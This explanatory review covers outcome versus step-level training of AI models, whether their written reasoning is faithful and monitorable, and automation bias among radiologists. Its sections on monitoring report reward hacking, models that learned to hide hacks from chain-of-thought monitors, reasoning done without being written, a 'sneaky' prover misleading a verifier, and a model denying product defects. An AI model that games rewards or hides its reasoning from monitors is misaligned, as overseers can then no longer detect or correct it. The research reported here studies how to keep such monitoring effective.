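
Reinforcement learning made DeepSeek's models better at giving the right answer on one attempt. Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training teaches a model to solve new problems or makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, *pass@k*, counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts is right. They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on answers. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew to tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than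 its trained version at 128 attempts.

For example, suppose a base model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and a second in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second.

| | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 45% | 50% |

The average success rate on one attempt has nearly tripled, but the model can no longer solve the second problem. Training that samples eight attempts per problem would have been unlikely to prevent this. At a 2% success rate, all eight attempts fail about 85% of the time, and when every attempt gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from comparing them.

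With many attempts, a model can also get the right answer by luck. Random guessing among the thousand possible AIME answers has about a 64% chance of hitting the right one in 1,024 tries. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. Of the 25 hard GSM8K problems that the base model had answered correctly, 24 had at least one correct answer with sound reasoning, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. The pattern was the same for programming problems, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible.

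By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. Outcome training can only reinforce what a model already does occasionally, while imitation can teach it something it would never have produced on its own. But DeepSeek-R1 had developed its own reasoning largely through rewards for answers, so this result doesn't make imitation the better source of new ability overall.

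Yue and colleagues present their result as a limit of current methods rather than of reinforcement learning itself. They tested open models of modest size and leave open whether much longer training would change the result. Sampling 32 attempts per problem during training instead of eight helped slightly, but the base model still eventually outperformed the trained one.

Others dispute this conclusion. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can extend a model's reasoning beyond the base model's if the training problems follow a planned sequence, or curriculum. Wen and colleagues (2025) object to pass@k itself and count an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) report in *Reward Granularity in RLVR* that Wen and colleagues found that rewards for final answers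 can also influence the reasoning. The AI-written proofs of 2026 don't settle the dispute, because it is unclear how much each stage of training contributed to the ability behind them.

The dispute matters less for a user who can't tell which of 256 answers is right. A hospital that ran a model 256 times on one X-ray wouldn't know which reading was correct, so it needs a single reading to be right. Outcome training makes that more likely, even if the model learns nothing new.

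### When answers are enough

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that learning from answers doesn't always need far more data than learning from step labels, even though step labels carry more information. The proof assumes a fixed collection of attempts, each with only a total score. The learner looks for a rule that scores every step so that the scores in each attempt add up to its total. The learner can then use those step scores in any method that needs them.

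With probability 1 − δ, the error when the learner uses these scores to predict how well a new policy will do is at most a constant times

*H*^(3/2) · √(*C* · log(|*R*|/δ) / *n*)

where *H* is the number of steps, *n* the number of attempts and |*R*| the number of scoring rules that the learner chooses among. *C* measures how well the data cover the new policy. It is the largest factor by which that policy is more likely than the data to reach some state and take some action there. If *C* stays the same, doubling the number of steps raises the bound by a factor of about 2.8, so long tasks need more data but not exponentially more.

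The proof has to rule out errors that cancel, because a scoring rule could rate an early step too high and a later one too low and still get the total right. But if many different attempts pass through the same state, the errors before that state would have to cancel the errors after it in every combination of earlier and later steps. This is possible only if the errors on each side hardly vary between attempts.

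Language models usually fall outside this favorable case. Jia and colleagues note that when a model writes token by token, its state is all the text so far, so two different solutions never reach the same state. *C* then depends on the probabilities of whole solutions and can grow exponentially with their length. For example, if a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of 20 steps, it is about a million times as likely to write the whole solution.

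Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, studies what happens without good coverage. In this model of a multi-step process, each step blurs the difference between a good and a bad start, and what the result reveals about an early step shrinks by a factor η for every step in between. With *n* results, a learner can evaluate steps up to about

ln(*n*Δ²) / ln(1/η)

steps before the end, where Δ² is the strength of the signal. For 10,000 results, a signal strength of 0.2 and η = 0.85, that is about 47 steps. At η = 0.90 it is 72. Going beyond this distance requires exponentially more results, and making many attempts from the same starting point helps little if they tend to succeed or fail together. Judging a step partway through solves the problem for the steps just before it, so Emadi recommends regular checkpoints rather than answers alone.

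Emadi's result applies where *C* grows exponentially, so it does not contradict the one by Jia and colleagues. A model can learn to get more answers right without learning which of its early steps were good, especially if it also learns to catch its mistakes later. Emadi's result can therefore also be consistent with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to write thousands of tokens by being rewarded for its answers. However, an improvement in answers is not enough for a reviewer who wants to trust each step.

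Some limits may not depend on the training signal. Guo (2026) argues in *The Deterministic Horizon* that the number and width of a model's layers determine how many dependent reasoning steps it can carry out before its accuracy collapses. Estimates for 12 model designs range from 19 to 31 steps, and training on ideal traces recovered less than four percentage points of the lost accuracy. Guo finds that models with access to outside tools do better, so the limit would apply to unaided reasoning.

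The theory is also relevant to labels like Math-Shepherd's. Jia and colleagues proved that rewarding a model at each step for its chance of success can teach it the wrong policy, whereas rewarding the change in that chance leads to the right one. In an invented example, a model has a 70% chance of solving a problem and can begin with method A or method B. Method A lowers its chance to 50% because it often picks the wrong next step, although the right next step makes success certain. Method B raises its chance to 90% whatever it does next.

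| | Chance after step 1 | Chance after the best step 2 | Sum of chances | Sum of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 50% | 100% | 1.5 | −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3 |
| Method B | 90% | 90% | 1.8 | 0.2 + 0 = 0.2 |

Method A is better for a model that can learn the right second step. Adding up the chances of success at each step favors method B, because it rewards the model at every step for being in a promising position. Adding up how much the chance changes at each step favors method A instead, because the total is always the final chance minus the starting one.

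### Comparing and combining the two signals in 2026

Palandye and colleagues compared the two signals directly as rewards in reinforcement learning, which Lightman and colleagues had not done. They trained a very small model, with half a billion parameters, on GSM8K. The step reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for writing far more steps than the reference had. They also tried weighted mixtures, and they checked the reasoning on 45 problems:

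| Reward | Right answers | Valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1% | 60% |
| Half and half | 57.4% | Not reported |
| 10% steps, 90% answer | 49.3% | Not reported |
| Answer only | 53.8% | 40% |

Rewarding only the steps gave the most right answers but the least valid reasoning, contrary to the claim in the paper's abstract that step rewards improved validity. The model earned credit for each matching calculation separately, so it wrote long solutions that repeated or contradicted themselves. Giving the answer a weight of just 10% prevented most of this, though the results are imprecise because there were only 45 problems.

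This step reward is also close to imitation because it compares the model's calculations with one human solution. A different valid solution may receive no reward. The result may not apply to larger models, which get enough answers right at the start to learn more from answer rewards.

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, combine the signals inside the reward model. Labelers for PRM800K stopped at the first mistake, and multiplying step scores means that a solution can never recover from one. But models now often notice an error and correct it. For each step, Gan and colleagues' reward model estimates a *break* probability α, that the step spoils sound reasoning, and a *repair* probability β, that it fixes an earlier mistake. If *g* is the chance that the reasoning was sound before the step, the chance afterwards is

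*g*(1 − α) + (1 − *g*)β

If *g* is 0.9 and the next step looks wrong, with α = 0.8 and β = 0, the chance falls to 0.18. If the model then catches its mistake, with α = 0.05 and β = 0.9, the chance rises to 0.91.

The chance after the last step depends on all the earlier estimates, so answer labels can train those estimates too. Gan and colleagues trained a reward model on a fifth of PRM800K and, for every solution with step labels, three with only an answer label. When the model guided a search for solutions, the results were 5.6% better on average than with a leading step-scoring model. When it supplied rewards for reinforcement learning, the gain was 2.1%.

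Fan and colleagues trained a step checker without step labels. Their model reads a solution, writes out its reasoning, marks each step as right or wrong, and then judges whether the whole solution is right. The reward depends only on that final judgment. Checking the steps carefully makes the judgment more accurate, so training also improves the checking. Uesato and colleagues had noticed a weaker form of this effect in their answer-scoring model.

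With 3,200 labeled solutions, the method raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on ProcessBench from 60.3 to 85.2. The model then outscored every trained step-scoring model in the comparison, as well as GPT-5.4-Instruct (79.4) and Claude-4.7-Opus (79.3), but not OpenAI's older o1-mini (87.9). Two earlier methods that used the same answer labels without written reasoning scored below 30, so the labels alone don't explain the improvement.

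The method depends on a close link between steps and results. In mathematics, knowing which steps are right is nearly enough to know whether the answer is right. The link is looser when a model uses tools to carry out tasks, because a task can succeed despite a bad action or fail despite good ones. On a test of finding the first bad action in such tasks, the same training raised the model's accuracy only from 43.7% to 49.1%.

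## Whether reviewers can read how a system reached its answer

One argument for training a system to imitate experts' steps is that this tends to make its work readable to experts, because it is rewarded for writing what an expert would have written. DeepSeek returned to imitation after outcome training left R1-Zero mixing two languages in its reasoning. But someone reviewing a cancer diagnosis also needs the steps to be faithful, meaning that they produced the answer, and the score in imitation training doesn't measure that. A system can accurately predict an expert's steps and conclusion without using the steps to reach the conclusion.

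In Yang and colleagues' maze experiment, one version of the network predicted the expert's search only as a side task. If the team had displayed that search beside each move, it would have looked sensible to a reader, but the network did not directly use it to choose the move. Another version did base its moves on the predicted search. Both versions copied the same expert, so the difference came from how the team built them.

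### Gaze paths, heat maps and written reasoning

Radiologists can easily read a predicted gaze path like GazeX's, but even a close match with their own paths doesn't show that the network used the path to reach its answer. A network that receives the whole X-ray could identify an enlarged heart from one region while drawing a path through others. Developers could test for this by covering the regions on the path to see whether the finding disappears, then covering the regions off the path instead to see whether it remains.

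Heat maps have a better claim to faithfulness, because software calculates them from the network's internal workings. Grad-CAM, a common method, computes

max(0, Σ αₖ*A*ₖ)

at each point of a coarse grid laid over the image. *A*ₖ is how strongly the network detects its *k*-th feature at that point, and αₖ is how much the score for the diagnosis would rise, on average, if the feature were slightly stronger. The map is hot where the network detects features that favor the diagnosis.

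Some methods fail a basic test of faithfulness. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced networks' trained weights with random numbers, which destroyed what the networks had learned. Grad-CAM's maps changed, as they should, but some other methods still produced nearly the same maps, which mostly traced the edges of objects.

In 2022, Saporta and colleagues tested seven heat map methods on networks trained to detect ten kinds of abnormality in chest X-rays. They compared the maps with radiologists' outlines of the abnormalities in X-rays from 500 patients, measuring how much each map overlapped the outline and whether its hottest point fell inside. A separate group of radiologists marked the same images to show how closely people agree. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but all seven did significantly worse than the second group of radiologists. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind on abnormalities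 that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places.

Reviewers should therefore trust a heat map least when the finding is a small nodule. But a poor match on the test may mean either that the map misrepresents what the network used, or that it correctly shows the network used something other than the abnormality. DeGrave and colleagues' heat maps were useful because they highlighted the text markers on COVID-19 X-rays, which no radiologist would have outlined.

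This is a reason for caution about training a network to make its map match a radiologist's gaze, as in *Eyes on the Image*. Such training makes the map more readable and may improve which parts of the image the network uses. But because the network was trained to produce a map that looks right, a map centered on the lungs is weaker evidence that the network isn't using a shortcut.

Researchers can test whether a chain of thought reveals what influenced an answer by changing the prompt and checking whether the reasoning mentions the change. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes such a test, in which models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, its reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. In the other cases, the reasoning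 usually gave a readable argument for the answer but left out the hint that had changed it.

The team then tried outcome training on difficult problems, expecting a model that needed its reasoning more to report it more fully. The share of hints that Claude mentioned rose at first, then leveled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. Rewarding right answers made the reasoning somewhat more faithful, but it remained far from reliable.

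### When training penalizes what a model writes

*Reward hacking* means earning a reward in a way the developers didn't intend, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI had a second language model, called a monitor, read a model's reasoning during coding tasks and flag reward hacking. Reading the reasoning could work far better than checking only the model's actions and outputs, and GPT-4o could monitor o3-mini, a stronger model.

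The next step was to penalize reasoning that the monitor flagged. A small amount of this training helped, but with more of it the model kept hacking and stopped mentioning it in its reasoning.

Google saw something similar in a small training run, not part of any released model, where a penalty accidentally affected the model's reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the run in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, hack-related wording in the reasoning fell by 61%, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

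If the signs of hacking track real hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned hacks fell from about 89 to 80. Anyone judging the run by the wording alone would have concluded that hacking had dropped by more than half. In a comparable run where training no longer had access to the reasoning, hack-related wording stayed about constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in wording. Two small runs can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

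Briefly grading a model's reasoning during training may do less damage. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally done this in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear reduction in how well monitors could read those models' reasoning, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

Training can make a model's reasoning less revealing even when the reasoning itself isn't graded. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note on experiments in toy environments, reports that penalizing a model's final output for mentioning a kind of cheating also removed the mention from its reasoning. The same network writes both, so what it learns about one carries over to the other.

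A badly chosen reward can have this effect with no penalty at all. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three models on three tasks in which the reward contradicted the instructions:

| Task | What the prompt asked for | What earned the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | A response within a word limit | Exceeding the limit |
| Judging | Scores for two responses that people liked equally | Favoring the one from Google's Gemini |
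| Coding | A correct program | Passing some tests and failing at least one |

For comparison, the researchers trained the same models with rewards that matched the instructions. The models whose rewards didn't match hacked in 87% of cases on average, and the others in 5%. A monitor that read only the prompt, its purpose and the reasoning caught 18% of the hacks. In the writing task, a model could reason about staying within the limit and then write three times as much. In the coding task, some models' reasoning shrank to phrases like "Output code". A more capable monitor did only slightly better overall. It did no better on the judging task, because the reasoning rarely mentioned which company's model had written a response.

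Yan and Hewitt also gave the reasoning from the writing task to a model that had never learned the hack. That model exceeded the length limit almost as often as when the reasoning openly stated the goal of exceeding it. The original reasoning had listed many topics to cover, which was enough to produce a long response without revealing the goal. Reasoning can therefore influence the result without showing a reader what the model is aiming for.

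Developers can use their remedy without knowing in advance what is wrong with the reward. A language model examines outputs that earned different rewards and describes what the reward seems to favor. The developers add this description to the prompt for half of the attempts in a new training run, then train the model to write the same reasoning without the description. After this training, the monitor caught 85% of the hacks. The models still hacked in 79% of cases, so the main change was that they wrote about it, for example "We need to produce buggy solution". The monitor also raised more false alarms about correctly trained models, especially on the judging task.

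Training a medical model could produce the same mismatch. A model rewarded for agreeing with radiologists' reports could write that it is looking for cancer while learning to predict what a radiologist would report.

These results aren't evidence against all process supervision. Penalizing a wrong calculation encourages a model to calculate correctly, because correct steps also help it reach the right answer. According to Yan and Hewitt, Kaufmann and colleagues had found that reasoning becomes obscure when the reward for the reasoning conflicts with the reward for the output. If a model is rewarded for an output it gets by cheating but penalized for admitting the cheating in its reasoning, it can earn both rewards by cheating without saying so. A radiologist who grades an AI system's written reading could create the same conflict by marking down an honest statement such as "the wording of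 the request suggests pneumonia".

### Reasoning that models don't write down

A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning has less need to write it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better pretraining, measured by *perplexity*, and to some changes in network design. Perplexity is the exponential of the average −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to each token of a text. An average of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

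Imitation trains a model to predict human writing, and the better a model gets at this, the more reasoning it can do without writing any. Imitation can therefore make written steps look more human while making them less necessary. In OpenAI's results, outcome training through reinforcement learning, along with training on model-generated text, can instead make a model better at controlling what its reasoning contains. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor, but expects monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models improve.

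Network design affects how much of a model's reasoning reviewers can read, because some designs let the model do more computation before each token. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gives the example of the looped transformer, a design that GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses. A looped transformer passes its internal results through the same layers several times, and none of that work appears as text.

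For *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute tested how well models could solve mathematics problems without writing out any working. The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a student at a high competition level about 40 minutes. The previous best was solving problems estimated to take such a student about 6 minutes.

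Other measurements also show a jump in what models can do without written reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on 43 benchmarks. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 had a 50% chance of answering questions that take people about three minutes. For frontier models, this time had doubled roughly every year since 2019. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that the newer model's time is probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour because the model solved nearly everything in the test set. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had forecast 7 minutes by 2028 and about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

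A radiologist usually needs only a few minutes to read a chest X-ray. Skill at mathematics doesn't translate directly into skill at reading images, but a model that can do this much reasoning without writing it down might reach a diagnosis first and then write an explanation for it. A chain of thought is better evidence of how the model reached its answer when the task is too hard for the model to do without one, because it then has to write out at least some of the necessary reasoning.

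An earlier OpenAI paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that longer reasoning was easier to monitor and that reinforcement learning had not materially reduced monitorability. But OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, which The Stack quotes, reports "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models. At most output lengths, Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. A result about one generation of models may not hold for the next, even if the developer uses the same kind of training.

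### Making outcome-trained systems readable

Developers can reward readability without giving a system expert traces to copy. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI did this with a *prover-verifier game* on grade-school mathematics problems. The prover was a strong language model that wrote solutions, and the verifier was a much smaller one that judged them. Training repeated three steps:

1. The verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct, with the known answers as labels.
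2. The prover learned to play two roles. In the helpful role it earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the sneaky role for wrong solutions that convinced it.
3. The team added the new solutions to the verifier's training data, so that it learned to catch the latest tricks.

The verifier became harder to fool over the rounds, and helpful solutions became easier for it to check. Human judges working under time pressure also grew more accurate on helpful solutions, although nobody had trained the prover on human judgments. They grew less accurate on the sneaky ones, so a model with a different goal could use the same skill to mislead people.

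Training only for right answers produced the most accurate prover, but hurried judges made nearly twice as many mistakes on its solutions as on those from before the training. Training with the game produced only about half as much improvement in accuracy. A developer might accept the lower accuracy for a system whose work people have to check. The experiment used easy problems with known answers, so it is uncertain how much accuracy would be lost on harder problems.

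The game makes a solution easy to check, but it doesn't make it a faithful account of how the model reached its answer. This matters less in mathematics, because if every line of a solution is valid, the answer is right however the model found it. Lean can likewise check a proof without any information about where it came from. With a written X-ray reading, a reviewer could agree that a nodule has a smooth edge and sits in the upper lung, but those statements wouldn't settle whether it is cancer. The reviewer would need to know if the diagnosis came from something else in the image.

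Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, aimed more directly at the connection between reasoning and output. For each prompt, the model writes several chains of thought, each followed by an output. Apart from an adjustment for length, the reward for a chain of thought is

log *p*(output | its own reasoning) − log(average *p*(output | each chain of thought))

where *p* is the model's probability of writing that output. Suppose there are four chains of thought, and the model would write a certain program with a probability of 0.8 after the first one and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the others. The average is 0.3, so the first chain of thought earns log(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If all four had said only "Output code", the probability would be the same after each and the reward would be zero. Reasoning earns reward for narrowing down what the model is about to do.

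A model could also earn this reward by inventing a private code that no reader would understand. To discourage that, the method penalizes the model for changing which outputs follow from a given chain of thought, so that words keep roughly the meaning they had before training. It uses no monitor and no labels for bad behavior, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade.

In the hardest test, the team started from a small model that they had trained to cheat on programming tests and hide it from a monitor. They compared their method with a control that simply rewarded longer reasoning:

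| Measure | Before | After the new training | Longer reasoning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that cheated | 86.3% | 26.6% | 64.4% |
| Programs that also passed hidden tests | 11.2% | 48.6% | 26.5% |
| Cheating that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| False alarms | 2.9% | 3.9% | 3.0% |

The reasoning in the last two columns was about the same length, so length doesn't explain the improvement. Most of the gain in correct programs came from the model writing different reasoning, which led to honest programs. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheating.

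Another model had learned to deny product defects to customers. The same training cut its denials from 55.6% to 24.5% of the cases with a defect, and the share of denials that a monitor caught rose from 39.5% to 93.1%. The method also partly reversed the harm from training a model to keep its reasoning short. On a set of difficult science questions, training for brevity had lowered a combined score for completeness and legibility from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The method recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss.

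Anwar and colleagues then checked whether the reasoning had become more faithful or just more informative. They cut the reasoning short to see how much the output changed, and had a language model judge whether the output matched the stated plan. Both measures improved for the coding model and the customer-support model. Before the training, the coding model often described a general solution and then wrote a program with the test answers built in. On three sets of harmful requests, the plans became more consistent with the answers, but cutting the reasoning short had no more effect than before. The team has not yet established whether the gains survive further training or a model's deliberate attempts at evasion.

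AlphaZero writes no reasoning at all, so people who want to learn from it have to look inside the network. Schut and colleagues searched there for chess ideas that human players lacked. They took positions where AlphaZero's search preferred one line of play to a clearly worse one, and recorded the network's internal activity along both. For each group of positions they looked for a direction **v** in that activity, using as few of the network's features as possible, such that

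**v** · **z**⁺ ≥ **v** · **z**⁻

where **z**⁺ is the activity along the preferred line and **z**⁻ the activity along the worse one. Such a direction stands for something that the better lines have more of.

Most candidates were useless to human players, so the team filtered them. They tested whether an idea was teachable by training an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, then checking whether that version chose better moves in other positions of the same kind. They tested whether an idea was new by checking whether activity from AlphaZero's own games accounted for it better than activity from human games did.

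Four leading grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions illustrating the surviving ideas. They studied AlphaZero's choices and calculations for those positions, then tried new positions built on the same ideas. All four did better the second time. There was no control group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice, and four players are too few to measure the size of the improvement. But the result is evidence that a system trained without human games can contain knowledge that experts can learn.

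The directions have no names, so the grandmasters had to work out each idea from examples, and some of AlphaZero's moves went against principles that strong players normally follow. The researchers also selected ideas that were teachable, so the grandmasters' success is weak evidence of how much of AlphaZero's play a person could learn to read.

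## Whether reviewers notice the errors

Whether an error is noticed depends on both the system and its reviewer. A chest specialist with ten minutes may catch a wrong X-ray reading that a tired general radiologist with one minute would approve. Developers therefore can't measure how detectable errors are by testing the system alone.

Training a system to imitate experts could make its errors easier or harder to notice. Reviewers can check steps they recognize. But a system that learned from radiologists may also overlook what they overlook, and a reviewer with the same blind spot will not notice the error.

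### When the system and the reviewer miss the same cancers

Suppose a radiologist misses 20% of cancers, an AI system misses 10%, and a cancer goes undetected only if both miss it. The share that goes undetected is

P(reader misses) × P(AI misses, given that the reader misses)

If the misses are independent, the second factor is 10%, and both miss 2% of cancers. If the AI misses 40% of the cancers that the reader misses, both miss 8%. The AI's overall miss rate is 10% either way:

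| Out of 1,000 cancers | Independent misses | Shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Both find it | 720 | 780 |
| Only the reader finds it | 80 | 20 |
| Only the AI finds it | 180 | 120 |
| Neither finds it | 20 | 80 |

The AI misses 100 cancers in each column. The reader catches 80 of them in the first and only 20 in the second, so detectability falls from 80% to 20% although neither the reader nor the AI has become less accurate. A less accurate AI could leave fewer cancers undetected. If it missed 30% of cancers, and its misses were independent of the reader's, 60 would go undetected, compared with 80 in the second column.

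Proof checkers are useful partly because they can catch errors that mathematicians tend to miss. For example, Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups in October 2026, and its work on the proof exposed errors in the published arguments.

### How much the misses overlap

In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran Mirai, the breast cancer risk model, on 114,229 screening mammograms from one US center to see what would happen if radiologists skipped the exams it scored lowest. Doctors diagnosed 864 cancers within a year of the mammograms. At a threshold that would spare radiologists about three quarters of the exams, Mirai missed 223 of the cancers, radiologists had missed 148, and both missed 82.

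If Mirai and the radiologists had missed cancers independently, both would have missed about 38 of the same cancers. Mirai missed 55% of the cancers that radiologists had missed, but only 20% of those they had found. At a more cautious threshold, which would spare radiologists 36% of the exams, both missed 19 cancers, compared with about 8 if their misses had been independent.

Mirai learned from later diagnoses rather than from radiologists' search procedures, so a model can miss the same cancers as radiologists without imitating how they search. Radiologists' suspicions influenced which cancers doctors found and when, so the diagnoses could have passed on some of radiologists' blind spots to Mirai. A simpler explanation for the overlap is that some tumors barely show on a mammogram, or weren't there yet, and no reader could have found them.

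Smaller studies also suggest that visibility matters. In *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms*, experts who re-examined 12 interval cancers judged that radiologists had missed visible signs of five, and the AI had marked all five. But *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, which covers women with earlier breast surgery or biopsy clips, reports that the AI located only 3 of 18 interval cancers. Nine of the 18 were found by magnetic resonance imaging, which can reveal tumors that a mammogram doesn't.

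People and AI also miss different kinds of cancer. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 cancers that either the AI or the human readers had found, but not both. The cancers the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those the human readers missed. The study selected cases where the two disagreed, so it doesn't measure how often both miss the same cancer.

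These studies each tested a single system or compared AI with people, so they don't show how much imitation adds to the overlap. To measure that, researchers would have to compare a system trained on radiologists' readings with one trained on outcomes, using the same images.

### Reviewers who follow wrong suggestions

Errors that start out independent can become linked once the reviewer sees the AI's answer. *Automation bias* is the tendency to favor suggestions from automated systems, even when the suggestions are wrong.

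Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The radiologists' own ratings were correct this often:

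| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap includes both the help from correct suggestions and the harm from wrong ones, because the comparison isn't with radiologists working alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, also cautions against applying the figures directly to practice because the AI was simulated.

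*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment with a real product that did include readings without AI. Ten readers from the UK's breast screening program, half of them with at least 14 years of experience, examined 60 mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with AI support. On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. An eye tracker recorded slightly fewer fixations per second on these images with AI support.

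These figures show how relying on an AI can lead readers to miss the same cancers it misses. If an AI misses 100 of every 1,000 cancers, readers would miss 29 of those 100 at 71% sensitivity and 61 at 39%. The test set contained far more AI errors than a screening program would, and readers may behave differently when no patient is at risk. But seeing the same images a second time is unlikely to explain why they did worse.

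False alarms had the opposite effect. On 14 normal mammograms that the AI had flagged, the readers' median specificity, the share they correctly passed as normal, rose from 21% to 39%. Readers can examine a flagged area and dismiss it, but they have no such area to check when the AI misses a cancer. The low starting figure suggests that readers were suspicious of the same harmless features that the AI flagged.

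Making an AI mark more areas so that it misses fewer cancers takes up more of readers' time. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the median reading time in this experiment was 25 seconds with no marks and 34 seconds with four or more.

False alarms can affect inexperienced reviewers more than experienced ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, the AI's false alarms reduced the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 63.3% to 23.3%. The share for very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%, but each group had only three readers.

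Reviewers can also be more skeptical of AI than of people. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) gave four radiologists mammograms that either another radiologist or an AI had already marked. The odds that the second reader corrected a wrong first reading were about twice as high if it came from the AI. Telling the second readers whether a person or an AI had done the first reading raised their correction rate from 13.6% to 19.1%.

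Most of this extra scrutiny went into removing the AI's false alarms. Across all the readings, second readers corrected 193 of 394 false alarms but only 20 of 52 missed cancers. They also dismissed 13 correct marks by the AI. So even when a system finds a cancer that the reviewer would have missed, the final decision may not change.

AI support can improve radiologists' overall performance despite automation bias. In the MASAI trial, it helped them find more cancers with hardly any more false alarms. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* describes an eye-tracking experiment in which AI improved detection by drawing more attention to suspicious areas. But average performance can improve even when radiologists do much worse on the cases where the AI is wrong.

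### Whether explanations help

An explanation could let a reviewer reject bad advice by showing what the advice is based on. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this with deliberately biased models in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants assessed nine written cases of acute respiratory failure for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 to see the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone.

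According to a summary by Patient Safety Learning (2023), the standard model with explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over the clinicians' baseline. Systematically biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not reduce the harm.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted the biased models' use of irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. An explanation can therefore correctly identify a shortcut without leading the reviewer to reject the answer.

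AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 experiment, led by the radiologist Filippo Pesapane, in which heat maps did seem to help. Six radiologists read 200 mammography exams, and the team secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. When radiologists saw the AI's rating before forming their own, they followed 36.1% of the altered ratings, compared with 17.8% with heat maps. Reading the image alone first offered little protection in this experiment, because radiologists who then saw an altered rating wrongly revised a correct reading in 33.9% of cases.

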